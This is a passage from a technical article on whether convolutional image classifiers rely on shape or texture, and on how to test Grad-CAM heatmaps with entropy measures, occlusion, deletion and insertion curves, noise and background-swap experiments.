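| | Overall shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
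|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when the image pieces became small. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended much more on texture, and many of those trained on medical images depended on colour.

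The changes differ in strength, which weakens the comparison. By the researchers' measures, a typical setting of the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. These percentages come from different measures and are not strictly comparable, but a network could lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more of the shape than smoothing removes of the texture. Shuffling also creates straight edges between the pieces, which natural photographs don't have. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that no filter removes one cue completely or leaves the others untouched.

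Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the damage. They described each image by a fixed set of simple measurements that involve no neural network. From these they computed $J$, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from a change is then

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{changed}}{J_{clean}}$$

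where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. It is 0 if the categories are as easy to separate as before. The researchers weakened texture by blurring and shape by warping the image, and compared the two at equal SDI. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

The matching may not be the only reason, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced both tools. At one setting without matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after blurring and 72% after warping, and three of the other four networks also lost more from blurring. But blurring weakens contours as well as texture, and at that setting it reduced one measure of shape to 57% of its original value. The researchers limit their conclusion to the tools, models and data they used, which seems right. Both suppression studies show that ordinary convolutional networks need fine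 detail, but part of the disagreement is about whether to call that detail texture or local shape.

### Whether texture bias is built in

Kayyam (2026) takes the opposite view from Burgert and colleagues in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a position presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Kayyam argues that texture bias results from the small filters and pooling of convolutional networks, so more data cannot remove it. The accompanying paper, *Position*, attributes most evidence for shape bias to local fragments of contour rather than the arrangement of the whole object. On this view, the fact that the ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy after the 3 by 3 shuffle is evidence against real shape recognition.

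Kayyam's experiments use images, 28 pixels wide, of squares filled with stripes and circles filled with dots. Shape or texture alone is enough to solve the training task. Size and position vary at random, and the texture stays inside the object, so a painted background cannot explain the results. After training on 5,000 images, the networks were almost perfect when shape and texture agreed. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture and accuracy fell sharply. The networks also did better with texture alone than with shape alone, so the cue conflict and cue suppression tests both indicated that they relied more on texture.

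This is good evidence that networks can ignore shape even when it perfectly predicts the class. The evidence that convolution is the cause is weaker, because a plain network without convolutional filters also did better with texture than with shape. The task may favour texture. A circle fills 79% of the square that encloses it, so the two shapes differ only near the corners, while stripes and dots differ over the whole object.

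Wolff and Wolff found that such differences in size can determine which features a network prefers. They trained small convolutional networks on simple images with three shapes, three textures and four colours, and varied how many pixels each feature occupied. The networks preferred the larger features, whatever their type. When the researchers shrank the large features and enlarged the small ones, the preferences reversed.

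Texture bias also depends on training. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training images substantially reduces the bias, while random cropping increases it. The paper also reports that convolutional networks trained directly on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Together with the rise to 81% after training on Stylized-ImageNet, these results are strong evidence that data can change the bias. Kayyam answers that such training changes the networks' behaviour without changing the mechanism, and that the bias returns when the images change.

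A test by Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, gives that answer some support. They generated pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A model scores only if it recognises both, so it cannot rely on the pieces alone. Training on stylised images raised the shape bias of convolutional networks considerably but had little or no effect on this score.

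Training can make a large difference even when the architecture stays the same. In the same test, a ViT-B/16 vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels recognised both images in 24% of pairs. Another ViT-B/16, trained to match images with text, recognised both in 78%, although the two had nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet. The best models were all transformers, so convolutional networks might be unable to score as high.

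## What a scattered map says about shape features

Suppose a network has learned the shape of a cat. A picture of a cat covered in elephant skin keeps the cat's outline, so the filters that detect the outline should still respond, and the heat in a Grad-CAM map should be on the cat. If the heat is instead scattered in patches across the picture, it seems to follow that the network has no such filters and has learned only textures.

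Inferring from a scattered map that a network has not learned shape features assumes that everything the network has learned will appear in the map. The inference is persuasive, and cue-conflict images seem well suited to it because they remove the texture that normally comes with the shape. But a Grad-CAM map contains only what raised one class's score on one image, and it might be spread out for several other reasons.

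### Who has drawn the inference

The clearest published case is *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), in which Lu, Thorat and colleagues trained networks on pictures that start out blurred, low in contrast and almost colourless and become clearer during training, much as a child's eyesight does. With a balanced setting, this raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 0.34 to 0.83. They then computed Grad-CAM maps for cue-conflict images at the last convolutional layer. They report that the new network relied mostly on patches spread over the shape, while an ordinary ResNet-50 gave more weight to small patches or "highly distributed background patches", and they interpret this difference as a stronger focus on shape. The maps come from a single trained instance, and the paper gives no measure of scatter.

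Their conclusion doesn't depend on the maps, though. On IllusionBench, which hides abstract shapes in natural scenes, the ordinary ResNet-50 identified the shape in 8.7% of images, and their most shape-oriented network did so in 36.2%. They also claim only that the ordinary network relies less on shape, not that it lacks shape features.

Arif, Yong and Mahalanobis (2022), in *Background Invariant Classification on Infrared Imagery*, come closer to the strong claim. They trained networks to tell tanks, trucks and armoured personnel carriers apart in synthetic infrared images. When they removed everything from a test image except the tank, most of the Grad-CAM heat still fell outside the tank. They took this as a reason to make the network learn "shape and structure" rather than background.

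*Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning* (2025) uses sensitivity maps instead of Grad-CAM. On style-transferred images, the maps for two of its networks highlighted irrelevant local features, while the maps for a third, trained with silhouettes, still concentrated on the object's contours.

Doshi and colleagues found a different pattern in a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, which has a high shape bias. In their attribution maps, the regions that mattered most to the model's decisions were often small, texture-rich fragments rather than the whole object. They conclude that stylised training does not fully improve shape processing. They do not name the attribution method for these maps, but they use Integrated Gradients for a later set that includes cue-conflict images.

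Researchers have taken both widely scattered and tightly concentrated heat as signs of poor shape processing. Each reading may be right for its own network, but without a rule for how much spread a shape-based network should show, almost any map can be read as evidence of poor shape processing.

### Measuring scatter

A number helps here, and entropy is a convenient one. Divide each cell's heat by the total, so that the values add up to 1, and compute

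$$p_{ij} = \frac{L_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}} \qquad H = -\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\ln p_{ij}$$

where cells without heat contribute nothing. If all the heat is in one cell, $H$ is 0. On a 7 by 7 grid, perfectly even heat gives ln 49 = 3.89, and heat spread evenly over ten cells gives ln 10 = 2.30. Raising $e$ to the power $H$ turns the result back into a number of cells, which is easier to picture.

Entropy doesn't depend on where the hot cells are, so it needs to be reported with the object share. Ten hot cells packed together on a cat and ten dotted around the background both give 2.30. The maximum entropy depends on the grid, rising to 5.28 for 14 by 14 cells. Entropies from different grids can be compared after dividing each by its maximum. Entropy, like the object share, should be measured before the map is stretched or rescaled.

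The most useful way to judge whether a map is "scattered" is to compare its entropy $H$ with that of the same network's maps for ordinary photographs of the same classes. There is no fixed value of $H$ above which a map counts as scattered.

### The texture may really be everywhere

In the earlier example, a cat covers 12 of 49 cells, elephant skin fills the whole picture, and every cell adds 1 to the "elephant" score. A faithful map for "elephant" is therefore perfectly even and has the highest possible entropy, 3.89. But each cell on the cat also adds 2 to the "cat" score, so the network does respond to the cat's shape.

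Replacing the background with white and recomputing the map would test this explanation. If the network responds to the skin wherever it appears, the "elephant" heat should shrink to the 12 cells on the cat, and the entropy should fall to ln 12 = 2.48. The network is the same, so the change can't be due to what it has learned.

Masking the background also changes the predictions. Doshi and colleagues found that it raised shape-bias scores substantially across 86 networks. For ordinary networks, the increase was about as large as the increase from training on stylised images.

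Some of the scattered heat may come from shape features, since the textures in these images can contain outlines. One example from Burgert and colleagues combines the shape of a boat with the texture of chairs. If pieces of chair are scattered over the picture, a filter that responds to chair legs will respond in many places, so the map for "chair" will be scattered too. Repeating the test with fur or skin as the texture would show how much these outlines matter.

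### Faint heat in full colour

Most software rescales each map separately, so a map with 0.02 in one cell and 0.01 in another looks exactly like a map with 2 and 1. Both maps also have the same entropy, 0.64, because their proportions are the same (two thirds and one third). A map that seems to show evidence from all over the picture may therefore reflect almost no evidence.

This is a particular risk when someone maps the shape class of an image that the network has classified by texture. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-50 gave a photograph of a cat a 71.1% probability of being a tabby. When style transfer gave the cat the texture of elephant skin, the network assigned 63.9% to Indian elephant, 26.4% to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6% to black swan. All other classes, including tabby cat, shared the remaining 0.1% or so. A map for "tabby cat" would still appear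 in full colour if any cell had positive heat.

The low probability shows only that the "tabby cat" score was far below the "Indian elephant" score, which does not prove that the heat was faint. A better test is to add up the heat before rescaling and compare the sum with that for the same class on the original photograph. If the sum has fallen to a small fraction of the original, the pattern of the remaining heat means little.

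### Two classes in one picture

A cue-conflict image has two plausible answers, and each has its own map. In the example with the 12-cell cat, the two maps look quite different:

| | Map for "elephant" | Map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Total heat | 49 | 24 |
| Share of the heat on the cat | 24% | 100% |
| Entropy | 3.89 | 2.48 |

Someone who maps only the predicted class, "elephant", sees heat all over the picture and may conclude that the network has no features for cats. The map for "cat" shows that the network does respond to something about the cat, but "elephant" scored higher.

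This could explain some of the difference that Lu and colleagues observed. In describing their method, they refer only to "a target class". If they mapped each network's own prediction, the maps for the ordinary ResNet-50 would mostly be for the texture class and the maps for the new network mostly for the shape class. The two sets would then differ much as the columns of the table do, even if both networks had the same shape filters. Mapping both classes for both networks would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of class.

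An empty "cat" map is harder to interpret, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out before ReLU. A filter for ears may have responded to the cat and raised the "cat" score, while a filter for wrinkled grey skin lowered it by more. Making one map from the channels with positive weights and another from those with negative weights can show whether this happened.

### Unfamiliar images and different training

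An ordinary training set contains nothing like a painted cat with elephant skin or a tank on a blank background. A filter's response to a blank area can be nonzero because networks usually add constants to the filters' outputs. Grad-CAM can therefore show heat in the blank background if the channels that respond there have positive weights.

The infrared networks had learned something about the vehicles. Arif and colleagues tested them on images in which a random solid colour replaced the background. Four networks with ordinary training scored between 62% and 70%, compared with 67% to 75% on the regular test images. Guessing among three classes would give 33%. The new backgrounds carried no information, so the networks must have used the vehicles to score this well, though they may have been using heat signatures rather than outlines.

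The simplest check is to map ordinary photographs of the same classes. If those maps are compact and only the altered images give scattered ones, the network's response to strange pictures is a likely cause. A better control is the 80 unscored images in the cue-conflict set whose shape and texture come from the same category. They look as painted as the rest, so if their maps are equally scattered, the conflict between shape and texture is not the reason.

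Training can also change how spread out a map is. Liu, Lehman and AlRegib (2020), in *Robustness and Overfitting Behavior of Implicit Background Models*, modified a ResNet-18 to produce its own maps of where it detected any class. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of data and kinds of augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as cropping and rotation). They measured sparsity, the fraction of a map's pixels that round to zero, so a lower value means a more spread-out map.

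| Training | Sparsity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the images, no augmentation | 0.762 | 57.7% |
| All images, no augmentation | 0.872 | 88.6% |
| All images, five kinds of augmentation | 0.760 | 92.2% |

The networks in the first and last rows had almost equally spread-out maps, although one was by far the worst of the three and the other was the best. These were not Grad-CAM maps, and the images were only 32 pixels wide, so the numbers may not carry over to Grad-CAM maps of larger images. But they are a good reason to compare scatter only between networks trained with the same data and augmentation. Lu and colleagues gave both of their networks the same augmentations, apart from the changes they were testing.

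### Coarse grids and averaged gradients

A coarse grid and interpolation can make the heat from a compact object look scattered. Repeating the map at a layer with a finer grid, preferably with HiResCAM, helps test this. If the grid was the problem, the heat should tighten around the object and the entropy, divided by its maximum, should fall. The coarse grid and interpolation don't explain heat several cells away from the object.

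Grad-CAM can also spread heat by averaging gradients, which can be checked by comparing its map with a HiResCAM map of the same layer. Averaging can't explain the maps from the last layer of an ordinary ResNet-50, because the two methods agree there.

### A map shows where, not what

Even a compact map on the object doesn't show that the network used its shape. Suppose that one channel responds to a cat's outline and another to its fur, and that both respond in the same cell:

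$$A^{outline} = A^{fur} = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

One network gives the outline channel a weight of 1 and the fur channel a weight of 0, and another does the reverse. Their maps are identical, although the first network classifies by shape and the second by texture. Grad-CAM adds the channels together, so the map doesn't show which one the heat came from.

Zhao and colleagues designed TextCAM to recover this information by analysing each channel separately. For each channel, it finds the images that activate it most and least, then uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same way, to identify how the two groups differ. It then weights the results by Grad-CAM's channel weights and picks the words that fit best. TextCAM returned "cube" for the final layer trained on shape and "blue" for the one trained on colour, even though the two layers' maps of a blue cube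 were nearly identical.

The words are a useful clue, but they describe what the images that activate a channel most strongly have in common, which may not be what the channel responds to. For example, a channel that responds to water might be labelled "duck" if many of those images show ducks on water.

In an ordinary photograph, heat on a cat could come from its fur, but in the cue-conflict image, elephant skin covers both the cat and the background. The cat fills 24% of the picture. If it has far more than 24% of the heat in the map for "cat", texture alone is an unlikely reason, because the skin beside the cat should have produced heat as well. The most obvious difference between the two areas is the cat's contours. The network may be using only the contours of the ears and eyes, so the map still doesn't show that it recognises the shape as a whole.

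### Shape information that does not decide the answer

The inference also fails if a network has shape information in its inner layers but uses little of it for the final answer. A map of the class score can't rule this out, so researchers have examined the inner layers directly.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* did this with two networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers froze the networks, recorded the activations of an inner layer for cue-conflict images and trained a simple linear classifier to name the shape from those activations. They trained another to name the texture. With 16 categories, guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The table compares the results for the last convolutional layer with the networks' own answers:

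| | Shape decoded | Shape given as the answer | Texture decoded | Texture given as the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77.9% | 19.3% | 65.6% | 32.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 16.3% | 80.9% | 41.1% |

ResNet-50's prediction matched the shape for about one image in six, but its last feature maps contained enough information to identify the shape in two out of three. In AlexNet, shape was even easier to decode than texture, although the network's predictions matched the texture more often. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a prediction dominated by texture does not imply that shape information is absent.

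Some shape information never reaches the final layer. In ResNet-50, accuracy for shape dropped after global average pooling, probably because pooling discards the positions at which the filters responded. In AlexNet, it fell across the fully connected layers. A classifier may therefore rely less on shape either because its final layer gives texture more weight or because earlier steps have already removed some of the shape information.

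The linear classifiers had an advantage over the networks because they trained on cue-conflict images. Their success shows that shape information is available, but it doesn't show that the network uses it. An untrained network would be a useful baseline, because even random filters can preserve some of an object's outline.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, included such a baseline. They froze a ResNet-50 and trained a small add-on of three convolutional layers to draw the outlines of objects from its last feature maps. A second add-on also had to assign the right class to each pixel. The scores are average IoU, in per cent:

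| Network beneath the add-on | Test images | Outline only | Outline and class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | ordinary | 58.0 | 6.0 |
| Trained on ImageNet, then frozen | ordinary | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained for this task together with the add-on | ordinary | 82.2 | 68.1 |
| Trained on ImageNet, then frozen | stylised | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Trained on stylised ImageNet, then frozen | stylised | 60.3 | 26.4 |

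Although ImageNet labels don't give an object's location, the frozen classifier and an add-on produced outlines on ordinary photographs that were almost as good as those from a network trained to draw them. But an outline is easier to find when the object and its surroundings have different textures. On stylised images, the ImageNet network's score fell to 45.7, and it could hardly assign classes. The add-on had trained on ordinary photographs, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, the result suggests that a good outline doesn't prove the network recognises shapes without help from texture.

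Islam and colleagues also estimated how many of ResNet-50's 2,048 final channels encode shape and how many encode texture. They compared pairs of images with the same shape but different textures, and pairs with the same texture but different shapes. Channels whose values agreed across the same-shape pairs counted towards shape, and those that agreed across the same-texture pairs counted towards texture. They estimated 349 channels for shape and 692 for texture. For a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

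These counts should not be taken literally. The same method gave 276 shape channels for BagNet-9, whose filters each cover an area at most 9 pixels wide and so can't respond to the outline of a whole cat. The method divides all the channels among shape, texture and a remainder, and always assigns some to each, so only the differences between networks are informative.

BagNets would also make a good control for scattered maps, because they lack whole-shape features by design. In the visual anagram test, they recognised both images in only 1% to 6% of pairs. If their Grad-CAM maps on cue-conflict images are no more scattered than a ResNet-50's, scatter is a poor sign of missing shape features.

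### What scattered heat does support

If the map is faithful and the total heat is not negligible, scattered heat shows that evidence for the mapped class came from many parts of the image. A scattered map for the texture class gives no information about shape. If the map is for the shape class and the heat is no denser on the object than elsewhere, this suggests that the object's contours added little to that class's score. If the same pattern appears with a white background and across many images, it is reasonable to conclude that the network makes little use of shape for that class in pictures of this kind.

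Going from little use to no features takes a decoder, trained on the inner layers and compared with one trained on an untrained network. For a cat with elephant skin that the network calls an elephant, the possible results are:

| Map for "cat" | Decoding shape from the inner layers | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Heat concentrated on the cat | not needed | The cat's contours raised the "cat" score, but "elephant" scored higher |
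| Empty or scattered | clearly better than from an untrained network | The network has shape information but hardly uses it for this answer |
| Empty or scattered | no better than from an untrained network | Training may not have produced features for this shape |

The last row still uses "may" because a linear classifier can miss information that a more flexible one would find, and one layer can lack information that another has. A good case that the features are missing would require failures at several layers, with more than one kind of decoder.

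## Checking the reading by changing the image

An intervention involves editing the image and running the network again. If the "cow" score depended on the grass, replacing the grass should lower the score more than replacing a region of the same size where the Grad-CAM heatmap shows little heat.

In the two-channel example, where the network mistakes a horse for a cow, setting the grass cell to zero lowers "cow" from 2.5 to 1 and raises "horse" from 1.5 to 2, so the answer changes to "horse". Setting the animal cell to zero lowers "cow" to 1.5 and "horse" to −0.5, so the answer stays "cow". The map for "cow" gives the exact drop in the "cow" score in each case, but it doesn't show which edit changes the answer.

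That example edits the feature maps directly. Removing the grass from a photograph means replacing it with something else, and the filters respond to the replacement too. This causes most of the difficulties with interventions.

The interventions support different claims:

| Intervention | What to measure | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Cover a patch, or delete pixels in order of heat | Fall in the class score | The score depended on that region |
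| Add noise to the object or the background | Accuracy over many images | The model depends more on one than on the other |
| Remove the object | How often the model still names it | The background can be enough by itself |
| Swap the background | How many predictions change | The model will fail when the background changes in this way |

The other two claims need different evidence. Showing where the heat lies requires an outline of the object, and showing that shape features are missing requires a search of the inner layers.

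### Covering one patch at a time

To make an occlusion map, a person slides a blank square across the photograph and records how much the class score changes at each position. If the score falls, the covered patch supported the class, but if it rises, the patch may have supported a rival class. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good balance between sharpness and smoothness in the map.

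"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" judged heatmaps by how closely they matched occlusion maps on 2,510 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. The average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. The paper concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the existing methods.

It still did not match the reference closely. If the values follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a rank correlation of 0.254 means that the hotter of two random places is also the more important one under occlusion about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

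Some of the disagreement between the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps is harmless. Large parts of a photograph hardly affect the score, so their ranking is mostly noise, and ReLU gives many of them the same Grad-CAM value, zero. The low correlation therefore doesn't prove that most of the maps were wrong, but it is too low for a Grad-CAM map to replace an occlusion test on any particular photograph. The experiments used VGG-16 and AlexNet, whose fully connected layers allow the averaging fault. Grad-CAM's lead over CAM may come from the modified network that CAM needs, not from a better formula.

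Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears in more than one place. If there is grass on both sides of a cow and either side is enough for the classifier to predict "cow", covering one side at a time barely changes the score. Finding duplicated evidence requires covering several regions at once.

### Deleting and inserting pixels in order of heat

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed two tests that do this. The deletion test replaces the hottest pixels first, then the next hottest, and so on until nothing of the photograph is left. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. Each test plots the probability of the class against the fraction of pixels changed and measures the area under the curve:

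$$D = \int_0^1 p^c(x_{-t})\,dt \qquad I = \int_0^1 p^c(x_{+t})\,dt$$

Here $x_{-t}$ is the photograph after removing the fraction $t$ of pixels with the highest heatmap values, $x_{+t}$ is the starting image after restoring those pixels, and $p^c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. A faithful map should have a small deletion area $D$ and a large insertion area $I$.

Suppose that the probability of "cow" starts at 0.9 and drops to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as the pixels are removed a quarter at a time, starting with those the map ranks highest. Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of 0.225. If removing pixels in a random order gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, the area is about 0.54. The pixels ranked highest by the map therefore matter much more than average. A random order is an essential control because the area also depends on the model's confidence and on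 what replaces the deleted pixels, so there is no fixed pass mark.

Petsiuk and colleagues start the insertion test from a blurred image, because pixels restored to a plain canvas can form a shape of their own. An oval region, for example, can make the network predict "balloon". In the deletion test they replace pixels with a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained.

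Researchers disagree about whether to trust deletion or insertion more. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, while insertion starts far from it. The paper also notes that insertion favours more spread-out maps. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few steps largely determine both scores, so the starting point matters. *SVD-Fusion CAM* gives more weight to insertion for brain scans because replacing tissue produces images far from any in the training set.

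Its results for 180 brain scans are a warning about both tests:

| Method | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.442 | 0.840 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.823 |
| LayerCAM | 0.492 | 0.806 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.556 | 0.706 |

LayerCAM comes close to Grad-CAM, although its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the network's final layer. A map can apparently do well by highlighting conspicuous tissue that the network also happens to rely on. The shape of the deleted region also matters. The paper's own multi-scale map had a worse deletion area than its coarser single-layer map (0.510 against 0.453). The researchers attribute this to scattered deletions damaging an image less than one solid hole does.

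### A broad map that beat a tight one

A map that fits neatly around an object looks more convincing than a diffuse one, but it may leave out evidence. Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, found an example in a small network that recognises 38 hand signs. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently at each position. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps covered the whole hand and somewhat more. These are the averages for 200 test images:

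| Order of pixels | Deletion area | Insertion area | Fall in confidence when only the highlighted area stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.211 | 0.605 | not reported |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.110 | 0.774 | 97.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.081 | 0.888 | 53.7% |

Ahmed and Syfullah conclude that the broader map is more faithful because the network gathers evidence from the whole hand. The deletion result supports this best, because deletion, if anything, tends to favour sharp maps, and Grad-CAM still scored better. The other results are weaker evidence, since insertion tends to favour broad maps and the last column compares images with different amounts left visible.

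They also conclude that the predictions depend on the hand and not the background. The deletion test shows only that the pixels Grad-CAM highlights most strongly matter more than random ones. Some of those pixels lie outside the hand, and the test did not place the same hand against a different background. A map that highlights the hand also could not show what the network had learned about particular people's hands. The network's accuracy was 96.4% when the same signers appeared in training and testing, but 85.2% when Ahmed and Syfullah held out six of the 36 signers.

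### A pass mark set in advance

Researchers who choose how many pixels to erase after seeing the results can usually find a number that makes the map look good. Imran avoided this in his study of a radio-signal detector. His study is a good model for such tests, even though the maps failed.

Since he had a clean version of every recording, he could express the effect of erasing a region as a fraction:

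$$\text{gap removed} = \frac{s_{signal} - s_{erased}}{s_{signal} - s_{clean}}$$

The three scores $s$ are the detector's outputs for the recording with the signal, the same recording after the erasure, and the clean recording. A value of 1 means the erasure undid the signal's whole effect.

Before the test, Imran fixed the rule for choosing the samples and the criterion for passing. Erasing the three hottest regions had to remove at least half of the gap in at least 9 of the 12 samples in a group. As a control, he erased random regions of the same size. None of the three groups of detections passed. He then looked at what happened with six regions:

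| Group of 12 | Samples that met the criterion with three regions | Gap removed, six hottest regions | Gap removed, six random regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference mistaken for a signal | 3 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Curved signals | 4 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| S-shaped signals | 7 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

With six regions, the maps clearly did better than chance. Three may have been too few because every image contained the same line three times, once for each panel of the recording. But Imran chose six regions after the original test, and he says so when he reports the result. Testing the six-region criterion on new samples would settle the question. If he had not written down the first criterion, readers might have seen only the better results in the columns on the right.

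The erasures also corrected how the maps were read for signals the detector had missed. For two of the three kinds of signal, erasing the hottest regions raised the score more than erasing random ones in 10 of 12 samples. Grad-CAM is supposed to mark regions that raise the score, so erasing them should have lowered it. Imran takes the result as evidence that the detector had registered the signals but counted parts of them against a detection. He had computed the maps at an intermediate layer, where Grad-CAM isn't guaranteed to be accurate, so they may have marked regions that affected the score but misrepresented whether those regions raised or lowered it.

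### Noise on the object or on the background

Adding noise is gentler than erasing, because the content of the region remains partly visible. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, used it to compare how much models depend on objects and on backgrounds. They built RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with an outline of every object. They then added random noise either inside or outside the outline, at seven strengths, and measured accuracy. From the two accuracies they computed relative foreground sensitivity:

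$$\text{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{obj}}{2\min(\bar{a},\, 1-\bar{a})}$$

where $a_{bg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the background, $a_{obj}$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar{a}$ the average of the two. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object does more damage. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, it is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. With 95% and 91%, it is 0.04 / 0.14 = 0.29. The denominator allows for the fact that a model which withstands noise well has little room for a gap.

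Most models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but the difference varied widely. ResNets trained to resist adversarial noise depended on the background much more than ordinary ResNets did. For the ship and bird classes, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the object.

Moayeri and colleagues also computed Grad-CAM maps and measured their overlap with the objects, using intersection over union (IoU). The average overlap was similar across models, although the models differed widely in their sensitivity to noise, so ranking them by their heatmaps would have missed most of the difference. This may be partly because IoU is higher when a map fills the object's outline, and partly because some of the models were transformers, whose maps depend heavily on the settings.

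The maps were more useful for finding out what in the background mattered. Moayeri and colleagues ranked the photographs by the average heat on the object minus the average heat on the background. The lowest-ranked photographs showed heat on water and coasts for ships, and on twigs and branches for birds. The noise experiment had shown that the background affected these classes, and the maps showed which parts of it might be responsible. Together, these results are good evidence that the models rely partly on water to classify ships. Replacing only the water would test this directly.

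The same amount of noise per pixel adds up to more noise in a larger region. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with equal total noise on the object and the background. They found nearly the same trends, although the differences between classes were slightly smaller.

### Removing the object and swapping the background

Adding noise to a region shows how sensitive a model is to it compared with other regions, but few models will be used on images with such noise. Testing whether a classifier will fail on a cow at the beach requires changing the scene behind the cow.

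Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020), in *Time for a Background Check!*, did this with 32 networks and 31,801 ImageNet photographs. In one experiment they covered the object with white and counted how often a network still named it:

| Network | Accuracy on the original photographs | Accuracy with the object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 74.3% | 0.89% |
| ResNet-101 | 80.7% | 1.55% |
| EfficientNet-b1 | 83.6% | 3.78% |
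| ResNeXt-101 (32x48d) | 87.4% | 5.88% |

All four networks did better than guessing. Some of the successes come from parts of the object that the boxes missed, such as unlabelled ants. The white box may also lower the success rates, since Bersch and colleagues found a higher rate in other models when they filled the gap instead.

In the other experiment, Sehwag and colleagues kept the object and replaced everything else. The more accurate networks lost less accuracy, even though they were also better at guessing the object from its surroundings. A network can therefore be good at using the background without needing it. Removing the object tests whether the background alone is enough for the answer, but this doesn't bear on whether the network will fail in a new setting. Swapping the background does, because it tests whether the network needs the original background.

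How much accuracy fell depended strongly on the new background. On PASCAL VOC, it fell from 95% to 75% with a plain white background and to 46% with a textured one. On Caltech101, another set of object photographs, it fell from 94% to 85% with white and to 74% with a texture.

### Edited images are unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that a fall in the score can mean either that the network lost evidence it had been using or that the edit introduced something strange. The VOC results illustrate this. The objects were the same and the original background was gone in both cases, yet the choice of replacement made a difference of 29 points. The same problem affects the cue suppression tests for shape and texture.

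Several remedies help, though none removes the problem:

- **Edit a control region.** If covering a cold region of the same size and shape does much less damage, strangeness alone is an unlikely explanation. But the hot region often has more detail, so covering it may change the image more.
- **Use more than one replacement.** A result that holds for grey, blur and noise is more convincing than one that holds only for grey. All three are still artificial, and blur can leave some of the evidence in place.
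- **Use real backgrounds.** Paste the cow onto a photograph of another cow's surroundings, and then onto one from a different class. Both images have the same cut edges, so the difference between the results is mostly due to the scene. Lighting, scale and an imprecise outline can still give the paste away.
- **Retrain on edited images.** The edits are then no longer unfamiliar, but the retrained network is not the one under inspection.

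Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey and trained a new final layer on the frozen features. Only the transformers regained high accuracy. This suggests that their inner layers kept enough information about the object, while those of the ResNets did not, at least in a form that a linear layer could use. The test doesn't show what the original final layer relied on.

Choi, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Cascading Class Activation Mapping*, argue that a heatmap tends to show only the dominant cue and isn't guaranteed to show all the evidence a model uses. They therefore cover the hottest region of each training image, train a new network on the covered images, compute its maps and repeat. The later maps show what else in the images predicts the label, but not whether the first network used those cues, since it may never have learned them.

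The most reliable remedy is to collect real photographs that combine objects and backgrounds in unusual ways. Heatmaps are attractive because they avoid this work, but a few dozen such photographs can be enough to reveal a large effect.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

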